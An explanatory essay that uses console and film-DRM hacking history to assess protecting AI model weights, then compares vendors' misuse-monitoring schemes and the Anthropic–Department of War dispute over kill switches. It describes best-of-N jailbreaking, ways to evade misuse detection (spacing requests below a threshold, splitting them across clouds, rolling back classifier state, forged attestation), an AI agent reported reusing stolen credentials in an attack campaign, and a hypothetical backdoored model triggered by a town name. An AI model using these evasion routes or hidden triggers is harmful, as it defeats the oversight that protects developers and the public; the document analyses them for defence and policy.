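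3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of a talk Chen gave the same month, adds that each start-up stage could use only the keys it needed, which then became inaccessible. The processor decrypted a game and stored it in memory encrypted with a different key. Because consoles sell below cost and the profit comes from games, Microsoft aimed to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600. It accepted that someone with a chip maker's laboratory could break in, but assumed that a games pirate wouldn't pay for one.

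Chen said that in nearly six years nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating, and called this a first in the history of consoles. He said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, which is harder to accept because Prado describes several exploits that let owners run unauthorised software on it.

In 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the Xbox One and its successors. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, it gave owners control of the virtual machine that runs apps but didn't allow piracy. Owners could already get similar control by switching on the console's official developer mode. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app the exploit needed, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

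In 2026, Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that completely broke the Xbox One's security. According to the abstract of the talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft could replace nearly every layer of the console's software and change its keys, so breaking one version didn't help with the next. Microsoft couldn't replace the boot ROM, the first program to run, because it was built permanently into the chip. The boot ROM contains only about 19 KB of code.

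Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM with two voltage glitches, brief drops in the power supply that make a processor misbehave. The first makes the chip skip the code that turns on memory protection. The second disrupts a copying operation so that the chip jumps to data the attacker has supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each glitch about a 1% chance of success, so both work about once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt a second, 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours. But finding the right timing first took Gaasedelen millions of restarts, on a chip whose normal debugging connections Microsoft had disabled.

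Microsoft can't patch the Xbox One's boot ROM because it is part of the silicon. According to a report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), the attack also reaches the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt games and firmware.

The design still succeeded by Microsoft's economic standard. The attack came about 12 years after launch, when Microsoft was already selling the next generation. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the attack impractical for widespread use and limited to the original model. Developer mode may also have helped by giving hobbyists a legal way to run their own software.

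### Films on disc and online

The film industry has had less success. Its first system for DVDs, the Content Scrambling System (CSS), encrypted each disc with a disc key. The disc carried 409 copies of this key, each encrypted with a different player key. According to the security consultancy ISE (2005), every player of a given model had the same player keys, so a key taken from one player worked in all of them.

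Attackers didn't need a player key, so even perfect hardware storage of the keys would not have protected the films. Each disc also carried a check value that let a player confirm it had the right disc key, and an attacker could use it to test guesses. The 40-bit disc key had about 1.1 trillion possible values. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, found weaknesses in the cipher that reduced the work to about 34 million steps, which an ordinary PC completed in under 18 seconds. An attacker with one player key could also work out the others.

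The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, gave each player its own set of keys, which could be revoked. Financial Cryptography (2007) reproduces the cryptographer Hal Finney's explanation of the system. AACS uses broadcast encryption, which lets a publisher encrypt one message for a very large number of devices while excluding a few. In a simplified version with eight players, the first disc carries the film's key encrypted for all eight as one group. If someone extracts player 3's keys, new discs carry the film's key encrypted for three smaller groups that exclude player 3: players 1 and 2, player 4, and players 5 to 8.

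*AACS* (2007), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), pointed out early on that revocation works only if the authority that runs AACS knows which keys have leaked, and that it can protect only future discs. A month later, a hacker called Arnezami extracted a key from a software player and said that it opened every existing disc, CITP reported. One key could do this because the authority had revoked almost nothing yet, so publishers were still encrypting their discs for the same large group of players.

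The first revocation did not stop copying. The authority had to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice, so new discs that excluded the leaked keys didn't arrive until about three months after the first player key appeared online. By then SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had secretly extracted a key from another player. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft waited for the revocation and then released an update that could copy the new discs, days before they officially went on sale. The old keys still worked on the old discs, and a contributor to a cryptography mailing list wrote in *AACS and Processing Key* that such a leak "ruins inventory".

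The film industry turned to confidential computing to protect 4K films. Its new system, AACS2, had secret specifications and ran inside Intel's SGX on PCs, as CCC's *Full AACSess* describes. CyberLink thought it impractical to make customers update their firmware, so its PC player, PowerDVD, also accepted machines with known security flaws. Researchers ran PowerDVD on one of these machines and extracted the attestation keys, according to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. Intel dropped SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors, so honest customers can't play the discs on PCs with those chips or newer ones.

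Google's Widevine protects streamed video on Android phones and other devices, and has three security levels. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (2023) explains that L1 and L2 use a TEE, and that L1 also protects the video's path after decryption. L3 relies on Google's own software, which hides the keys by making its code hard to follow. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) describes how researchers bypassed this by searching the program's memory for 128-byte blocks that contained a known marker, one of which was the device's root key. L3 devices share the keys to each film, so L3 is only as secure as the weakest version that streaming services still support, and they keep supporting old phones to reach more customers.

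The loss was limited because the researchers could decrypt only the video tracks meant for L3 devices. A streaming service can therefore reserve its best picture quality for L1 devices. A developer can limit its losses in the same way by sending only smaller models, such as Google's Flash, to less secure sites.

### What the failures have in common

The most damaging leaks were of secrets shared by every device. Huang needed to open only one Xbox, and Hotz's publication of one key affected every PlayStation 3 already sold. A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving each site its own key for the weights. But the weights are the same everywhere, so a thief needs to decrypt them at only one site.

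CSS failed partly because its cipher was weak, but the console attackers exploited implementation errors. Microsoft sent a key over an unprotected bus, and Sony reused a number that should have been different for each signature. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, complain that recent research on circuit-board tampering often cites console hacks to justify new sensors but rarely discusses implementation errors. A developer would be wise to have outsiders review its key broker and serving program before it pays for a more tamper-resistant case.

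Software makers can fix some errors after the sale, but not those in a boot ROM. Bushing and colleagues counted 30 million Wii consoles with vulnerable boot code. Nintendo had the same problem with the Switch in 2018, when, according to Prado, a researcher showed that an owner could take over the console with a piece of wire and a USB cable. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new hardware.

### Are weights more like games or films?

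People have drawn different lessons from this history. In the LessWrong dispute about Anthropic's cloud hosts, one commenter cited the long record of successful hardware attacks, while Max Hodak pointed to the threat of prison as a deterrent.

Microsoft has used the Xbox to argue that hardware can resist its owner. In *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) quotes an old rule of computer security that a machine in an attacker's hands is no longer yours, then adds "We aspire to do more" and cites the glitch protection in the Xbox One X. Prado thinks the consoles' lessons also apply to medical and industrial devices, though the threats may differ. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues connect film protection to confidential computing by using PowerDVD as one of the cases in their study of Intel's SGX. Seto later worked on TEE.fail.

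The Xbox One is the most encouraging precedent for a developer, but model weights resemble films more than games. A copied game needs a console that will run it, so each pirate has to modify a console, and a cost of $600 per console can stop most of them. Decrypted weights run on any sufficiently large set of AI chips, just as a decrypted film plays on any screen, so a thief has to pay for the attack only once.

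A thief might spend far more to steal a frontier model than to break a console's security. The $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4 is 130,000 times Microsoft's $600 target. With that much at stake, an attacker can justify paying for the electron microscopes that Huang did without and the laboratory work that Microsoft assumed nobody would pay for. States are the most likely to try, and they don't fear a lawsuit like the one Sony brought against Hotz.

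It also changes what counts as a good success rate. If pirates modify 1% of consoles, the console maker loses about 1% of its customers. A developer loses the whole model if one site fails. Suppose it has 300 sites, and each has the same independent chance of leaking the weights in a given year:

| Chance that a given site leaks | Chance of at least one leak among 300 sites |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
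| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

These percentages are only illustrations, and the risks wouldn't really be independent. If all the sites use the same processor, one new attack could endanger all of them.

Someone who stole model weights would also have more reason to keep quiet. Console hackers usually publish their work, and SlySoft couldn't sell its product without revealing that it had a new key. A government that copied a model could use it for years without telling anyone. The developer wouldn't know that a key needed revoking, and the lack of known thefts would be only weak evidence that its protection worked.

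### What a developer can do that Sony couldn't

A developer with a few hundred sites has options that aren't practical when the devices are in millions of homes. It can choose its customers, record the serial number of every processor and inspect the machines. It can make firmware updates a condition of service, which CyberLink thought impractical for PowerDVD. If someone finds a flaw in a boot ROM, replacing the processors in 300 servers would be expensive but possible, whereas Nintendo could hardly replace every Switch.

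Monitoring and inspections would make an attack like Bliss harder to carry out on a working server. A developer with a live connection would easily notice thousands of restarts, and an inspector might notice soldering on a circuit board even at an air-gapped site. But an attacker could find the right timing on another server with the same processor, then use the customer's machine only for the final attempts.

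A contract can also make the customer responsible for losses. The developer might ask for a large deposit, or require the customer to insure against theft by its own staff. Either would give the customer a reason to guard the machine. However, few insurers are likely to cover the full cost of a frontier model, and money wouldn't undo the harm if a hostile state got the weights. A government customer might also refuse such terms.

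Console makers have another penalty that developers could copy. Prado writes that the owner of a modified PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network, which many players value more than free games. A developer could similarly refuse all future models to a customer that attacked its server. Most customers would care about this, since they can already use the current model legally and will soon want a better one. Legal access also removes much of the motive for theft, just as letting owners run Linux seems to have removed much of the motive for hacking the PlayStation 3.

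Rapid AI progress makes it easier to limit the commercial loss from theft. A film can sell for decades, so AACS had to protect old discs indefinitely. Developers now often replace their best models within months, so protection that lasted as long as the PlayStation 3's would outlast most of a model's commercial value. But a stolen model keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones, even after better models have made it less valuable.

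A thief can also wait until the protection is broken. Gaasedelen's attack decrypts games that Microsoft encrypted in 2013, and a customer that keeps a server and its encrypted weights could likewise try again whenever someone publishes a new attack on the processor.

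## Monitoring misuse when the customer keeps the records

A customer with legal access to a model can do harm by asking it for help, without stealing its weights. Developers' usage policies forbid some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When the model runs on a partner's cloud or in the customer's building, the partner or customer controls the traffic, and the developer has to enforce its policy with whatever that party lets it see.

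### Four controls

Training the model to refuse is the most portable of the developer's four controls. The refusal behavior is part of the weights, so it goes wherever they go, and a host that can't read the weights can't train it away. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user keeps rewording the same request, often hundreds of times, hoping that one variation gets through. If each variation had an independent 1-in-200 chance of success, 500 variations would give the user a 92% chance of at least one success.

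The developer can also run classifiers, separate models that read each prompt and response, blocking any that look dangerous. Classifiers need no human help, but they run in the serving software, so whoever controls that software could leave them out.

Some misuse gets past both because no single request looks bad. Suppose a model receives three requests from different accounts at one company: one for the name of the database a hospital uses, one for a way to test that database for a known flaw, and one for a script that compresses a large folder and uploads it overnight. An IT department might need any of these. Somebody has to store the records and review them across sessions and accounts to recognise a planned theft.

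If the review finds misuse, the developer can suspend the account.

| Control | Partner's cloud | Connected customer site | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Work |
| Classifiers | Work, though the cloud company may run them | Work if attestation covers them | Work if attestation covers them, but go out of date |
| Review across sessions | Works if someone keeps the records | Depends on what the customer shares | Only the customer can do it |
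| Account suspension | Takes effect when the operator acts | Takes effect when a heartbeat or key lease runs out | Takes effect when a lease ends, if there is one |

AWS operates Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic presumably has to ask AWS to close an account. (Withdrawing a whole model, as in the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, is a separate matter.) At a customer's site, the developer's main difficulty is finding evidence that would justify suspending anyone, because most of it is in the customer's own records.

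### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic designated two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable, the generally available version, has extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse.

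Anthropic required every prompt and answer to be retained for at least 30 days on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own service. Some business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after replying. Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the new rule overrode those agreements for any traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no opt-out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Anthropic's service rejects requests to Fable 5 from an organisation that hasn't turned retention on, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

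Anthropic argued that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can analyse many requests together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that checks each request alone can't connect a password stolen on Monday with its use on Thursday. This supports keeping records for some time, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued that it needed 30 days specifically.

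By default, no one at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a reviewer from a small approved group could open it, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. The location of Bedrock customers' records was less clear. In its launch post, quoted on the forum mirror Hacker Neus, AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary if they opted into retention. By October, Anthropic described the same records as staying in AWS. Either the arrangement had changed or one of the descriptions was wrong.

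According to Help Net Security, regulated companies generally accepted the argument for monitoring but objected to Anthropic's staff doing the review. Many of these companies handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their rules restrict who may see these documents. The companies would also have had to notify their customers about a new data vendor and rework their contracts.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

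Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. A group of bank security chiefs had spent months on the design, so the work must have begun before OpenAI previewed a rival system, 13 days before Anthropic's announcement.

The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In December, Anthropic's documentation still required 30-day retention for Covered Models, but eligible customers could use EFS instead and store the records themselves.

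With every option switched on, EFS works as follows:

- **Storage.** The prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud account. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec.
- **Keys.** The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and controls the audit log.
- **Detection.** Automated systems search a rolling window of records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic runs them on the services it operates, while Amazon runs them on Bedrock and Google runs them on its Google-managed service.
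- **Flags.** When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they send the customer a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
- **Human review.** Only the customer's staff may read the conversations. They review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Anthropic's detection software has to decrypt the records to search them, so customer-held keys don't hide the text from it. But the customer can see when Anthropic uses the keys. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that every operation the company performs with a customer's key will appear in the cloud provider's audit logs.

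Customers choose the storage, the keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could store its own records and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. Using the full set of options also disables some features. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background, doesn't accept new batches, and its hosted agent service doesn't run.

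In its documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. The clause doesn't exempt EFS. If it applies there, Anthropic could keep copies of the conversations that these customers most want to control, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. A customer should ask Anthropic to settle this in the contract.

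EFS entered public beta on 23 November 2026 for eligible customers of Bedrock, Google Cloud, Claude Platform on AWS and Anthropic's own platform. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Applying through Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, doesn't guarantee access. By early December the list of Covered Models had grown to six, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Between the announcement and the beta, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It therefore seems to have served them for nearly three months without the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. It may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk, or it may have feared losing them to OpenAI.

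### OpenAI's version sends a signal to OpenAI

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. As in EFS, customers with zero data retention keep their content on infrastructure they control, and automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, since the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

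The main difference is who receives the alerts. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity. OpenAI can act on these without seeing any text. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant records.

Suppose OpenAI receives nine high-severity cyber alerts about one bank in a week. It can't tell whether the bank's security team is testing its own systems or an intruder has stolen an employee's account. But it can ask the bank, and suspend the account if it doesn't get a convincing answer.

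OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention on particular models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its developer documentation described this measure, called "Safety Retention", in November. Once retention is on, OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before making the change, which gives a customer who is misusing a model time to stop, and the customer still holds the earlier records. Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes no comparable step.

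Google leaves more of the monitoring to the customer. Customers use its logging and detection tools for Gemini on their own sites to do their own checks, and Google's published instructions for the connected edition don't mention sending misuse flags to Google. This may be reasonable for Gemini Flash, but it would be harder to defend for a model with the abilities of Mythos.

The customer stores the records in all three arrangements compared here:

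| | EFS with every option on | Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Gemini on a connected customer site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs detection | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | The customer |
| Who receives the flags | The customer | The customer, with a summary for OpenAI | The customer |
| Who may read flagged text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's under Safety Retention | The customer's staff |

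### When the customer is the misuser

EFS should work well when the customer and Anthropic want the same thing. If a bank employee uses Claude to plan a fraud, or a thief uses the bank's stolen credentials, the bank wants to know. Its security team can look at the transcripts, identify the account and close it, probably faster than Anthropic could. The same is true of an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions and breaks into an internal database.

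A company deliberately misusing Claude would receive the flags about its own misuse. Its staff could dismiss each Safety Case as a false alarm and tell Anthropic they found nothing. The company also controls the storage and the keys, so it may be able to delete the evidence. Refusals and single-request classifiers would still limit the misuse, but Anthropic introduced retention because those can miss a coordinated attack.

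Anthropic may learn a little without the customer's help. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under EFS, it could notice that one customer sets off far more warnings than similar companies. It couldn't tell from the results alone whether the cause was an attack or a security company's legitimate work.

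Some customers fall between these two cases. A software company may build a product on Claude and sell it to thousands of other businesses. The company then reviews flags about its own customers, and it loses revenue whenever it closes an account. It might still act honestly, but it has less incentive to stop misuse than a bank has to stop a thief.

A careful attacker could also try to stay below the detection threshold. Anthropic hasn't published the length of its rolling window, but suppose it is 30 days and the system needs four related requests to recognise a pattern. An attacker who sends one request every 11 days never puts more than three into the same window. A 40-request operation would then take 14 months, so the monitoring would still slow the attacker considerably.

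It would be quicker for an attacker to split the work between clouds. Amazon and Google each run detection inside their own environment, so an attacker with accounts on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform could send a third of the requests to each. Anthropic would need to combine signals from all three, and its announcement doesn't describe a way to do that.

The large banks that helped design EFS probably pose little risk of deliberate misuse, because regulators supervise them and they have much to lose. The weakness matters more if Anthropic extends EFS to companies it knows less well, or if a developer sells to an intelligence agency whose work includes hacking.

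### Classifiers that the customer can't remove

If the developer builds the classifier into the measured program that serves the model, a host that removes the classifier can't get the key that decrypts the weights. The program runs the classifier on every prompt before the model can answer, and on every answer before the customer receives it.

To detect patterns, the program also has to remember earlier requests. If it stores this history on the customer's disk, the customer can restore an old copy and erase any warnings recorded since. A counter in tamper-resistant hardware prevents this, as it does for revocation lists. The program should also treat the whole site as one account, because a customer that issues its own access keys can split its requests among many of them.

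The program could also suspend the site by itself. After 20 serious flags in a month, for example, it might stop answering until it received a signed message from the developer. This would allow an air-gapped site to be suspended without waiting for its lease to end. But a false alarm could leave a hospital that studies dangerous viruses without its model for days, because nobody outside could check what had happened. The developer would therefore have to set a high threshold, and someone misusing the model might learn over time to stay below it.

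Attested classifiers also fail if the attestation fails. A customer that forged an attestation report with a key stolen through the TEE.fail attack could obtain the weights and run them without a classifier. Few companies would do this, but those that would are also among the most likely to misuse the model.

### Sealed logs and outside auditors

The serving program can also make its records tamper-evident. It adds to each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering or deleting one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Suppose the program has logged 2 million requests by the end of March and sends the developer the latest fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the text. If the customer later deletes request 700,000, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get a fingerprint that doesn't match the developer's. Anthropic calls the records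 in EFS "Sealed Safety Data", so it may already do something similar.

The customer can refuse to open a sealed log. The customer could also destroy the whole log or its key, and the developer would know only that the records were gone. The contract should therefore treat a missing log as a breach. The developer could also refuse to renew the key lease unless the customer can show that the log is complete.

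Somebody other than the customer still has to read the records. An outside auditor with the right clearances could read them without showing them to the developer. Random sampling wouldn't find much. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. The auditor should start with the flags and check how the customer dealt with each one. If the program writes the flags into the sealed log, the customer can't hide the ones it dismissed.

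Outside scrutiny has some precedent. Anthropic has let two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test its safeguards. But they tested Anthropic's own systems, with its consent. An auditor of customers' traffic would need every customer's consent, and customers hiding misuse would prefer a developer that didn't ask for audits.

### Retention rules on the customer's premises

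Anthropic applies the 30-day rule wherever it offers Covered Models. AWS offers Fable in some AI Factories and promises that prompts and answers there stay in the customer's data centre and that Anthropic has no access to them. The two commitments are compatible because the rule requires somebody to keep the records but doesn't require Anthropic to see them. AWS could store the records inside the factory and run detection there, as it does on Bedrock.

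AWS also promises that nobody, including AWS, can access a customer's sensitive AI workloads. Automated detection fits that promise only if "access" means access by people. Amazon hasn't explained how the retention rule works in AI Factories, and AI Factories aren't among the services on which EFS entered beta. Storage space is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each would fill 600 gigabytes in 30 days, which fits on a single drive.

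If the factory uses the EFS design, only the customer will see the flags, and a customer that misuses Fable can ignore them. A summary like OpenAI's would help. It could give the number of alerts in each category but no text, and the customer could inspect it before sending it. At an air-gapped site, the courier who brings a lease renewal could carry the summary out.

Some customers would refuse even that, because a sudden rise in cyber alerts could reveal that an operation was under way. The developer would then have to trust the customer's own reviewers or offer the customer a less dangerous model.

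## Claude and its rivals on classified networks

A government that runs a model on a classified network can refuse to admit the developer's auditors and couriers, or even to share a monthly count of alerts. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. The lawsuits produced sworn testimony about how much control a developer has over a model after handing it over, which developers and hosts usually keep private.

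### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" (broadly, letting weapons select and attack targets by themselves).

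In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's AI platforms, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, allowing all lawful uses would permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

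On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

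Amodei (2026) refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". On 2 March, Michael had written the memo in which he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

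### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the designation under that law in March and ruled against it on 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law concerns covert acts, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

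Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive.

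The rulings differ in large part because the two laws are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin thought the department had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Neither court told the department to keep using Claude. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reports, and the deadline for removing Anthropic's software was 29 September. In September, the department said it had stopped using the company's products.

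On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Anthropic therefore seems to have begun December with one designation set aside and the other in force.

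### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He repeated the warning under oath on 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in a sworn statement three days later that Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)).

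Lin's order sets out his account of how a version of Claude reaches a classified system:

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Its part in deployment ends there.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
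3. The department approves the model for use.
4. The model then stays as it is. Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
5. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block a request.

Soldiers and analysts get access to Claude through companies other than Anthropic. In an arrangement announced in 2024, the defence software company Palantir offered Claude inside its platform, on Amazon's cloud, for data classified up to Secret. Amazon presumably hosted the model, and Palantir did at least some of the work of operating it. If anyone outside the government could have cut off Claude there, it was Amazon or Palantir.

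Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone might not be strong evidence. But the department and its contractors had the machines, and the department had good reason to prove him wrong. It said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes, but it never claimed to have found any. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the warning about a shutdown and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government later told Lin that live access was "not DoW's true concern", and its own argument relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. Anthropic likewise told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)).

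Anthropic therefore can't have tied these copies of Claude to a heartbeat or a key lease that it controlled. Either mechanism would have helped protect the weights and would have made Michael's first warning true. The order doesn't mention confidential computing or say whether the department and its contractors could read the weights.

Anthropic supplied Claude through contractors, so without a technical off switch it could also have tried to end a contractor's licence or press the contractor to stop a particular use. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic put into the record named the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the exchange raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to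 stop working".

Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop it. A defence contractor would also have strong reasons to side with the military in this dispute. Still, this is a more realistic worry than a hidden switch, and Ramasamy's account of the technology doesn't resolve it.

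### The risk in the next version

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly train a future version to misbehave. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a related concern about undisclosed guardrails built into the model. Hidden training of this kind is technically possible. For example, a model trained to give wrong coordinates only when a prompt mentioned one particular town would pass every test that left out the town.

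Lin rejected the argument for lack of evidence. The government hadn't shown that its tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one while it investigated. If hidden behaviour is the danger, replacing Claude with OpenAI's models or Gemini doesn't remove it, because the department would still be relying on a supplier, though one it trusts more.

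The judges in Washington were more receptive. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This doesn't contradict Ramasamy, because an army can run the same version indefinitely, but an opponent may have something much better after a year or two.

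The majority's reasoning also applies to things Anthropic does openly, such as training Claude to behave in certain ways and restricting its use. Under this reading of the law, good intentions don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" meant something deceptive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that Congress hadn't aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

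### What OpenAI and Google accepted

At the height of the dispute, OpenAI announced an agreement for the department to deploy the company's models in a classified network (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department shared OpenAI's principles on human oversight of weapons and its opposition to mass surveillance, Tom's Hardware reports. Those positions appear close to Anthropic's two red lines.

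The difference probably lies in what the contracts forbid. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, so OpenAI and Google have presumably accepted the clause. A customer can share a supplier's principles and still keep the right to do anything lawful. Amodei thinks the law on surveillance has fallen behind, and that right would cover lawful surveillance that a flat prohibition would have ruled out.

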